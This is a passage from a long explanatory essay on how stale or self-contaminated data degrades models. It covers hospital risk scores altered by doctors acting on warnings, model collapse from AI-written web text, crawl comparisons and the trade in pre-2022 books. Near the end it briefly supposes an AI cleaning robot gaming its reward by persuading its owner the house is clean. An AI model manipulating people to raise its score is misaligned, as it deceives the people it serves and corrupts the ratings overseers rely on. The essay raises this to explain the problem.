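Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, point out that if half the records are real and the other half are a shifted copy, nobody can tell from the data which half is real. They propose methods that return a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is approximately correct. Bad records that could change the answer greatly have to look different from the good ones, so the methods can separate the records into groups. The list has to grow exponentially with 1/ε² to reduce the error of its best answer to ε, according to *High-Accuracy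 List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025).

A small set of verified records can then identify the right answer on the list. Charikar and colleagues show that the number needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. They assume that the verified records come from the distribution of interest, and the council's old trips no longer quite match it. But if the new trips form two groups 10 minutes apart, the council can still use old trips that are only 0.25 minutes out of date to tell which group is clean. It can then average that group to get an estimate that is current and nearly free of the app's effect. With delays of 1 minute, the groups overlap too much for this to work.

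## Hospital risk scores, where both problems have been measured

A hospital risk score estimates a patient's risk of an event such as septic shock or death after an operation, so that doctors can act early. Researchers have used hospitals' large files of date-stamped outcomes to measure how quickly these scores go out of date and to simulate how the scores contaminate later records.

### How one recovery misleads the next model

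*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a score for ward patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The score predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will drop too low within the next six hours. Suppose one woman's score is high, and her doctors start fluids and hydrocortisone at once. Her blood pressure stays up and she recovers. Her record now shows the measurements that set off the warning, followed by no drop in pressure. If 1 stands for a drop and 0 for none, R⁰ is 1, R is 0 and the contamination, C, is −1.

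One such record makes little difference, but a retrained model may learn from hundreds. Suppose 30 in 100 patients with her measurements would get worse without a warning, and early treatment prevents this in half of them. The new records then show a risk of 15%. If the hospital sends warnings only for risks above 20%, it sends none for the next 100 such patients after retraining, and 30 of them get worse. Retraining on those patients raises the score to 30% and restores the warning, so the score keeps switching between 15% and 30%. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining reaches a stable model doesn't cover this case, because a small change in the score near the threshold has a large effect on treatment.

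Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, had already warned that acting on predictions may change the data. The change may be too small to matter, depending on how often doctors act on a score and how well the treatment works.

### EuroSCORE and the improvement in heart surgery

Researchers judge a risk score mainly by its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient who had the predicted event scored higher than a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the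 event.

EuroSCORE, introduced in 1999, predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The score's overestimate of deaths grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7.

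The predictions rose because patients became riskier, while deaths fell because their care improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found the same pattern in a national series from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 80 and over, the average EuroSCORE prediction rose from 14.2% to 15.0%, but the share who died in hospital fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. Surgeons may have accepted riskier patients because care had improved. The mix of cases and the outcome for a given case had therefore both changed, and reweighting the old records could correct only for the change in case mix.

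EuroSCORE's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have noticed nothing wrong. Van Calster and colleagues report a similar result for models of kidney injury built on 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals. Through 2012 the models increasingly overestimated the risk, whichever algorithm the researchers had used, but their AUC was still about 0.75.

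*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) attributes EuroSCORE's problem to rapid improvement in patients' outcomes. The score might have caused some of that improvement, if surgeons took extra care over the patients it rated as high-risk. The national figures aren't enough to tell how much, but better surgery and anaesthesia would have made the score outdated anyway.

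Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, explain that this loss of calibration made a successor, EuroSCORE II, necessary. It was released about 13 years after the original and soon lost calibration too. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023), by a committee of the Netherlands Heart Registration, covers 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Quarterly death rates ranged from 1.9% to 3.6%, while the average predicted rates ranged from 3.4% to 4.2%. According to the EuroSCORE website, the model needs recalibrating again, and a third version is in development.

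A new score can already be out of date. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an event becomes steadily more common during a five-year window, a model trained on that window is calibrated to the middle of it. Researchers updating a score often either add the new records to all the old ones or use only the recent ones. Jenkins and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and doubt that either option is best.

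### Retraining in a children's emergency department

Frequent retraining works well against staleness when the model hasn't influenced the records. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, tested it on 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model uses information available at triage, soon after a child arrives, to estimate the probability that the hospital will admit the child. Adding up these probabilities gives a forecast of the beds needed, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 give a forecast of 1.2 beds.

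The researchers trained the model on the first year's visits and then ran it through the next five years as if it were in use. They compared nine retraining schedules, from weekly to every three years, with a model they never retrained. Their measures included the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an admission, 0 for a discharge), so lower is better. The score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 with none. Predicting a 20% chance of admission, the overall rate, for every child would score about 0.16.

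That seemingly small difference mattered for planning beds. In 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day, the static model's daily forecast was wrong by 10.6 beds on average, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly. Spread over about 184 visits a day, an error of 10.6 beds is less than 6 percentage points per child. Errors of that size add up over a day when they are all in the same direction, but they add only about 0.003 to the Brier score, which mostly reflects how hard it is to predict what will happen to any one child.

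The static model predicted too few admissions, and the drift was greatest from 2022, when COVID-19 cases in Western Australia were at their highest. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing.

All of this was done on past records, and no doctor or bed manager saw the forecasts. The forecasts therefore couldn't have influenced the records, so retraining made the model's data more current without adding contamination. Even in real use, contamination would be less of a worry here than with a sepsis score, because a bed manager wants to know how many children the hospital will admit, whatever influences those decisions.

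### Retraining after doctors have acted

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. It used data from 130,000 critical-care admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. The patients and their test results were real, but the researchers changed some of the recorded outcomes to represent successful treatment prompted by the models.

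They chose the strength of that treatment themselves rather than estimating it from a real therapy. In each run, they changed the outcome from "event" to "no event" for a fixed share, between 0 and 75%, of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged. At 5%, acting on the model prevents one in 20 of the events it correctly predicts. They also changed the outcome to an event for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, to simulate staff paying those patients too little attention.

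In the first scenario, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. The researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained the model on one, applied it to the next, changed that period's outcomes and retrained the model. After each retraining, they reset the alarm threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died. This kept its sensitivity fixed, so the damage appeared in its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

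With a treatment effect of only 5%, one retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a loss of 39%. The model now raised false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance stabilised after one or two retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the sepsis example. Shuffling the patients' admission dates made little difference, which suggests that the changed outcomes caused the decline, not a trend in the patients.

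The 39% loss was an extreme result. Specificity fell by an average of 20% across all the retrainings, from 0.60 to 0.48. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives a range of 9 to 39% for the loss after one retraining in the version of the study published in 2023.

When treatment prevented 50% of the predicted deaths instead of 5%, the average loss rose only from 20% to 31%. This may be partly because the assumed rate of neglect stayed at 1%. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 0.44 correctly flags 90 of them and clears 396 of the 900 who would survive. Treatment at 5% then prevents four or five deaths, while neglect causes about four among the patients who had looked safe. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the model has to flag more patients who look safe, which lowers its specificity. Vaid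 and colleagues say that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but the size of the loss at 5% probably depends a good deal on the assumed rate of neglect.

The second scenario shows how one score can contaminate the records used to build another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of a model that helps prevent sepsis and therefore some of the deaths that would have followed. In the simulation, doctors first used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers then built a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had come within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Treatment with a 5% effect removed 18 of those deaths from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. With a 50% effect, it removed 185, and specificity fell to 0.54. Although the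 records predated the new model, use of the kidney model had already contaminated them.

In the third scenario, doctors used both models at once. When they acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction no longer applied. Acting on 10% of the correct warnings invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 of 23,053 death predictions. At 75%, the figures were 5,841 and 6,962, and the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell by more than a quarter for each model. This measure counts every invalidated prediction as a failure, even if it would have come true. Unlike in the first two scenarios, neither model was retrained. Treatment prompted by one model made the other's predictions out of date within days.

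Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections for the first two scenarios. One added an input showing which patients' doctors had acted on an earlier prediction, and the other removed those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Models relied too heavily on the added input, and removing patients left fewer examples of the event being predicted. Both corrections also require a log of which predictions doctors acted on.

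### A score that seems to fail because it works

A risk score's measured accuracy can fall even if nobody retrains the model. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this with an existing hospital model. When the model flagged a patient who had not received treatment, they added treatment with a chosen probability. If that patient had suffered the event, they removed the event with another chosen probability. They then tested the unchanged model against the changed outcomes.

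As both probabilities approached 1, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although the model still predicted just as well what would have happened without the extra treatment. The AUC fell because doctors saved the high-scoring patients, so most of the remaining events happened to patients with low scores.

This affects other measures too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate, and the score flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

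| | Treatment has no effect | Treatment saves half | Treatment saves all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of unflagged patients who deteriorate | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A hospital that took these figures at face value would scrap the score when it was saving the most patients. Only the two rows about unflagged patients stay the same, because the score doesn't change their care. Ansari and colleagues prove that these rows stay the same as long as doctors respond only to warnings. The rows would change if staff also watched unflagged patients less closely, as Vaid and colleagues assumed.

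### Harmful predictions that come true

A score can also do harm and look more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose their radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

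Suppose equal numbers of patients have slow and fast tumours. With treatment, 70% of those with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast ones survive six months. If the patients with fast tumours go untreated, their survival rate drops to 30%. The survival gap widens from 20 points to 40, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

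Calibration would give the hospital a clue, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new outcomes, it would predict 30%, and the clue would disappear. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for certain transplant patients, and the hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10%. Those patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the records would never show it.

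Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC after deployment means harm. It depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
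| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row. A new treatment that doctors give only to patients with a high risk score belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC is good news. The table applies only if the model divides patients into two groups on a single feature, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Few real hospitals meet these conditions, and the study used no patient data.

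The same paper proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes that nothing else has changed. In a real hospital, worsening conditions could cancel out the benefit of treatment and leave the calibration unchanged.

### The hospital's dilemma

A hospital with an ageing sepsis score has to decide whether to retrain it. Suppose that when the score was new, 40 in 100 patients with a certain pattern of measurements went into shock. Better routine care has since reduced this to 30, and acting on the score's warnings reduces it to 15. To decide which patients need a warning, doctors need to know the risk without one, which is 30%. The old score is 10 points too high, but a retrained one would be 15 points too low. If early treatment prevented only a tenth of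 these cases instead of half, the rate in the new records would be 27%. A retrained score would then be only 3 points too low, and retraining would be clearly better.

The hospital sees only a prediction of 40% and an outcome of 15%. Like the council with its bus times, it can't tell how much of the difference came from outside causes, such as better routine care, and how much came from the system itself. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a heart-risk tool already in use, predicts that the tool will lose accuracy for both reasons.

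The kind of decline doesn't reliably identify the cause either. A falling AUC isn't a dependable sign of successful treatment, even though the ranking collapsed in the simulation by Ansari and colleagues while EuroSCORE lost its calibration but kept its ranking. The static model in Perth fell from an AUC of 0.852 to 0.799 although nobody had acted on it, and in the second scenario of Vaid and colleagues, contamination lowered the new model's AUC of 0.86 by at most 0.03. A change in the rate of events among unflagged patients is a better sign that something other than the warnings has changed, as long as staff treat those patients as they did before.

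Evidence from scores in use leaves the same doubt about the cause. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation and found that calibration drifted in all of them. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* notes that calibration worsened earlier and more consistently than discrimination. That resembles EuroSCORE's decline but doesn't rule out an effect of the systems themselves. The cause was much clearer when one hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, as ACP Internist reported, because the pandemic had changed the patients.

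The best-known disappointment is a sepsis model from the software company Epic, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The company had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such a drop could partly reflect useful warnings, because a warning looks false if doctors act on it and prevent the sepsis. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the same model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. If the model could flag 80% of cases, doctors would have had to prevent almost nine in ten of the flagged cases to produce that result, so poor prediction is the more likely explanation.

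The evidence that scores go stale comes from hundreds of thousands of real operations, but the evidence that retraining makes them worse comes from simulations with assumed treatment effects, so nobody yet knows how much damage retraining does in real hospitals. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* found signs that many models in use lack any plan for updating. Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to start recording when doctors act on a prediction, because the changed outcomes stay in patients' files permanently. Without that record, a developer who later uses the files can't distinguish a patient saved by a warning from one who was never in danger.

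## Web text for training language models

Web pages rarely indicate whether a chatbot helped write them, so language model developers, like a hospital with no log of its warnings, usually lack a record of how AI affected their data. But they can choose pages by date, because Common Crawl usually publishes a new crawl, a copy of billions of web pages, every month or two.

The invented figures for "email" show how staleness and contamination compare for a single word. In the old records, 60% of people leave out the hyphen, but now 70% do. Suppose chatbots always leave it out. If they wrote a share c of today's pages, a new crawl would show 70 + 30c per cent, which would be as far off as the old records when chatbots wrote a third of all pages. If chatbots left out the hyphen exactly as often as people do, their pages would not distort this estimate, however many there were.

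A language model learns many such frequencies at once, and some have changed far more than others, so only experiments can show whether old or contaminated data does more harm overall. Early research focused on a more dramatic danger, that errors would build up as each model learned from the output of the one before it.

### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the deterioration of models that train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues formalised the idea, and their 2024 paper made it widely known. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes how it unfolds. A model first produces too few rare patterns, while its average performance still looks stable. Over several generations, the output becomes less varied and less accurate. In extreme cases, models produce nonsense and lose abilities.

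Rare cases go first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose an expression appears on one in 1,000 pages that people write, and each model trains on 1,000 pages and then reproduces the frequencies it saw:

1. The first model trains on 1,000 human pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression.
2. If none does, the model never uses it.
3. The second model trains on 1,000 pages by the first. It can't learn an expression that the first model never used. Even if the first model did use it, the new sample may miss it.
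4. Each later model can lose the expression in the same way, and none can get it back.

The table gives the chance that an expression has disappeared after one, five and ten models.

| Human pages with the expression | One model | Five models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Over many repetitions of the whole process, the rarest expression's average frequency would stay at one in 1,000, but the expression would die out in most repetitions and become much too common in a few. Ott uses the same property, which mathematicians call a martingale, to study two simple cases, linear regression and fitting a bell curve. Collapse is certain in both unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in the collection.

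Real models train on far more text and give some probability to phrases they have never seen, which slows the loss of rare cases. But a model that favours its most likely answers, like the photo tagger that labelled everyone "nurse", loses them faster. The damage can also be hard to notice. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which models kept writing fluently after their factual accuracy had started to fall.

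### Replacing old text or adding to it

Model collapse became famous through a scenario in which each model's output replaces its training data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that new text on the web normally joins the old. When they kept the human data and added each model's output to it, the models did not collapse.

A simple average shows why this matters. Let v be the variance due to chance when a learner estimates the average from one batch of data. If each batch comes from a model of the previous batch and replaces it, every batch adds v, so the variance after n batches is nv. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the collection and adds v/k². The total is then:

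v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This never exceeds 1.65v, no matter how many models follow. After ten batches it is 1.55v, compared with 10v under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for linear regression.

The limit applies only to errors due to chance. If every model shifts its output by δ in the same direction, the shift in the accumulated collection after n batches is δ(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). This grows without bound, but slowly, reaching 1.93δ after ten batches compared with 9δ under replacement. A steady supply of new human text would cap the shift, as in the bound by Taori and Hashimoto.

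Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so web training data look more like the case where data accumulate. Myakala and colleagues object that accumulation assumes someone can tell human data from synthetic (model-generated) data. The date is enough to identify old text as human, but not to identify the new human text that would cap a shared bias.

Another 2024 paper, *Strong Model Collapse* by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, claimed that collapse could occur even if only 1% of the training data were synthetic, meaning that adding more data would stop improving the model (summarised in Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*). Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by training a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories. They expected larger models to reduce the problem but not remove it.

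The "email" example shows how a small share of chatbot-written records can stall improvement. If chatbots wrote 1% of the records, even an unlimited number of records would give an estimate of 70.3% instead of the true 70%. Beyond about 23,000 records, that error is larger than the typical error from chance, and collecting more soon makes little difference. But the estimate is only 0.3 points too high, while the old records are 10 points too low, so contamination can stall improvement and still matter less than using old data. Kang and colleagues also point out that the theory behind these warnings relied on stylised models, and that the experiments with language models were simple.

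### Synthetic text in large training runs

Kang and colleagues tested the warnings on a much larger scale in October 2025. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each. The web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text from it. It rewrote web pages in clear, well-organised English, turned pages into questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters about keywords taken from the pages.

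Kang and colleagues trained their main models on web text alone, synthetic text alone, or mixtures with one-third or two-thirds synthetic text. They then measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of English text from The Pile, a collection of training text. Both test collections are older than ChatGPT, so models trained on synthetic text gained no advantage from its resemblance to newer AI writing.

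Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast when the training set was large. In a finer search, the best share of clearly rewritten pages settled at about 30%. Textbook chapters did worse, and a model trained on them alone had a notably higher loss than one trained on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds fell behind it.

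Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful for training than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain, and its clear rewrites were less useful than the 8-billion model's. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, as collapse theory predicts. Although Common Crawl's word frequencies were closest to those of the test text, models trained on it alone did not perform best.

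These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any synthetic text is harmful. They are weaker evidence about AI text that gets into a crawl by accident, because Kang and colleagues chose the prompts and the rewritten pages kept information that people had supplied. Since the original pages were unfiltered, rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning them up, and the gain over well-filtered pages could be smaller. The models also went through only one round of training, whereas collapse is supposed to build up over several.

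Developers may be able to prevent collapse by choosing which synthetic examples to keep. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses a learner that sorts cases into two classes and is trained on labels from an imperfect generator. If ρ measures how well the generator agrees with the truth, the share of wrong labels is arccos(ρ)/π, or about 10% when ρ = 0.95. A selector then determines which examples the learner is trained on.

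If the generator is poor and the selector is excellent, the learner does best with easy examples, those far from the selector's dividing line between the classes. Dohmatob and colleagues show that learning from selected examples can stay stable when learning from all of them would collapse. They confirmed their predictions on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. Most web pages have no correct label to check, so an equally reliable selector would be much harder to find.

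Myakala and colleagues tried removing suspected AI text directly. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts with AI-generated text, which made up 70% of the collection, and divided the result into 37 small pieces. They ranked the pieces using a score based on vocabulary and predictability, then removed the most suspicious ones before training a small model. They expected this to restore accuracy lost because of the AI text.

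The model already recalled seven of the eight facts before any removal, so there was little to restore. It still recalled seven with 60% of the pieces gone, but only five at 75%, because the score-based removal had started to take out documents that contained the facts. When simple repetitive templates replaced the AI-generated text, the model recalled all eight facts at the start and six at the end.

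Myakala and colleagues attribute the result to the experiment's design. The model always trained for 40 steps, whatever the size of the collection, and trained on the few factual documents often enough to memorise them. They conclude that the test can't show whether removing AI text restores accuracy. It does show that a filter that removes too much can discard valuable human text.

### The FineWeb comparison of 96 crawls

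A more direct way to compare old and new web text is to train the same model separately on each crawl. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reports such a comparison for 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024. After basic filtering and removing duplicates, the researchers took two random samples of 27 billion tokens from each crawl and trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on each. Training the 192 models took more than 60,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

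The team averaged the benchmark results from the last three saved versions of both models for each crawl. Some crawls gave far worse results than others, and the last few did well. To explain the differences, they examined the most common web addresses and checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the crawls, but found nothing conclusive.

Hugging Face then asked whether AI text might have helped. It judged no detector reliable enough, so it counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant until the crawl from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that AI text did not seem to drastically harm models of this size, but that the test could not show whether the text helped.

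The count can't measure how much AI text there was, because people also write "delve" and much of ChatGPT's output contains none of the seven expressions. The comparison has the same weakness as the council's bus figures, since nobody knows how well a 2024 crawl would have done without AI text. Other changes in the pages might have raised the scores while AI text lowered them.

The choice of tests matters too. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) lists the project's eight standard benchmarks, which are multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and academic subjects. All are older than ChatGPT, so knowledge of recent events would hardly have helped, and being up to date probably isn't why the later crawls did well. Chatbots often write in an orderly, explanatory style that may suit such questions. Text in that style could be a poor guide to how people write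 to their friends, but these benchmarks don't test that. Hugging Face also warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence, with a different design, in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They further trained six existing models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web crawls made after each model's original data ended. For most models, these crawls ran from March 2024 to mid-2025, when chatbots produced far more web text than at the time of the last FineWeb crawls.

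On 13 general tests, every model's average accuracy stayed within 0.01 of its original value. Five of the six models got better at answering questions about news from after their original data ended, while the sixth, a small model, got slightly worse. The largest gain, for a 7-billion-parameter model, was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. On true-or-false questions about newer events, even the most successful model corrected 25.3% of its answers but got 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right.

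Öncel and colleagues used only pages that an automatic filter had rated as highly educational, which probably removed much of the worst AI text. They also reported the result from the best of several training settings for each model. Their figures combine the benefit of new facts with any harm from AI text, so a larger gain could hide a small harm. Still, a developer deciding whether to update a model cares about the combined effect, which was mostly positive.

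None of these experiments found as clear a harm from AI text as Thomas and colleagues measured from the age of web text. On this evidence, age has been a bigger problem than AI text for models trained on filtered general web pages up to mid-2025. That could change as the share of AI text grows, and it may already be different for subjects that change slowly.

### Mixing old crawls into new training

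Developers can combine old crawls with new ones. In their month-by-month study, Li and colleagues compared ways of mixing old pages, mostly from before ChatGPT, into each update. This mixing, called replay, is meant to keep the model from forgetting the old pages.

With half-and-half replay, half the text in each update came from the newest month and the other half came equally from all earlier months. With equal replay, the method described earlier, the newest month supplied less than 1% of the text by the end. The table shows how much higher or lower the updated models' perplexity was than that of a model trained on all the months together. Higher figures are worse.

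| Text in each update | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the newest month | Pages from later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | 8.5% higher | 1.1% lower | 15.6% higher |
| Half new, half old | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher | 16.3% higher |
| Equal share from every month | 0.1% higher | 4.5% higher | 17.8% higher |

Half-and-half replay prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly worsened performance on current pages. Equal replay did almost no better on old pages and clearly worse on new ones. When Li and colleagues combined half-and-half replay with smaller adjustments at each successive update, the model nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years and needed 2.6 times less computing.

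The best mixture depends on the subject. Old pages help with mathematics and hurt with programming questions, as described earlier, and the effect can be large for software documentation. On PyTorch's current documentation, the model's perplexity was about the same as the benchmark model's with new pages only, but 13% higher with equal replay. For NumPy, a much older library, equal replay narrowed the gap from 7% to 4%. Going back to old crawls to avoid AI text is therefore riskiest for a programming assistant, and might even improve a mathematics tutor.

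Old crawls mattered less than expected for facts in Wikipedia. Models trained only on new pages remained competitive on facts that had not changed, and they sometimes answered questions about a given month best after training on crawls from years later. Older facts evidently stay on the web long enough to appear in later crawls.

New crawls also contain many old pages. Öncel and colleagues report that only about 30 to 40% of the web addresses in their crawls had never appeared before, though some of the other pages may have changed since. They think this repetition explains why most of their models improved on older news as well.

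Old pages that keep reappearing in later crawls may be better than those that don't. Hugging Face split a 2013 crawl into documents that resembled ones in later crawls and documents that didn't, then compared the two parts. The second part, about 10% of the text, contained more advertisements and keyword lists and gave worse results. A developer who adds an old crawl for its unique pages may therefore be adding mostly low-quality text.

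Li and colleagues were trying to prevent forgetting, and their results don't separate the benefit of clean text from the benefit of old subject matter. Replay nevertheless limits the share of AI text in the training data. If a fifth of the newest pages came from chatbots and the old pages contained no AI text, an update split evenly between the two would be one-tenth AI text. Replacing new pages with old ones does little harm for general web text but more for programming, where the newest pages are the most useful.

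### The trade in printed books from before 2022

A printed book is a more reliable source of old text than a web page because nobody can edit it after printing. In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which has a large database of books, was offering to find printed books for AI training. According to TechSpot, the offer covered orders of 1,000 to 1 million books, mainly from before 2022. ISBNdb's website described such books as "structurally guaranteed to be free of this contamination". *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) recounts that ISBNdb also promised secrecy, because a headline about an AI company destroying two million books would attract little sympathy.

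Nine days after the report, ISBNdb withdrew the offer and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book. It called the page "a test of market interest", according to 404 Media. The advertisement is therefore evidence of what ISBNdb thought AI companies might want, but it doesn't show that any of them bought books through the company.

The guarantee was only partly right, since other software could generate text before ChatGPT. The website also called books "peer-reviewed", but only some academic books are.

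The evidence that AI companies buy and scan books is much better. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* that, according to court records, Anthropic bought millions of books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company told Sataua that it buys books through ordinary commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones. In that statement, it confirmed the purchases but did not give the absence of AI text as a reason for them.

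Amazon has confirmed less. In August 2026, 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* described how a tracking device hidden in a book led to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scanned large shipments of books. *AirTag reveals Amazon scanning, destroying books for AI training* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that the tracked book came from an order of about 1,000 titles. Amazon said that it buys books to help develop and improve its products and services, but did not tell City AM which products it meant (*Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’*).

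Companies have other reasons to buy books. Many contain carefully edited text that isn't available online. Buying them may also be legally safer than downloading them. In Anthropic's case, a federal judge ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use, but the company settled separate claims about books it had downloaded from two online libraries. Large purchases of old books therefore don't show that laboratories consider recent web text too contaminated to use.

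Booksellers' accounts don't establish the buyers' motives either. One bookseller told 404 Media that weekly sales had risen from about 20 books to hundreds since April 2026, and suspected that AI companies were funding the purchases because the buyers were indifferent to price. Online marketplaces usually hide customers' identities, so sellers can rarely check such suspicions.

One request looks like an attempt to find text that is both clean and fairly recent. Sataua reports that a company called 2077AI e-mailed Dutch booksellers a list of 3,001 titles for shipment to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, shortly before ChatGPT's release. The e-mail did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions about what the books were for.

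## Learning human preferences from records an AI could not alter

Most of the contamination described so far is a side effect. OpenAI, for example, gained nothing when podcast hosts started saying "delve". But a system that learns its goal from people may do better by changing what they say.

Many AI systems learn from reward, a numerical score for what they do, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often estimate what people want from their choices or ratings, because it is hard to write as a formula. If the system is still learning its goal while it acts, its actions can affect the ratings as well as the results. For example, a cleaning robot could get a high score by cleaning the house or by persuading its owner that the house is clean enough.

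### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

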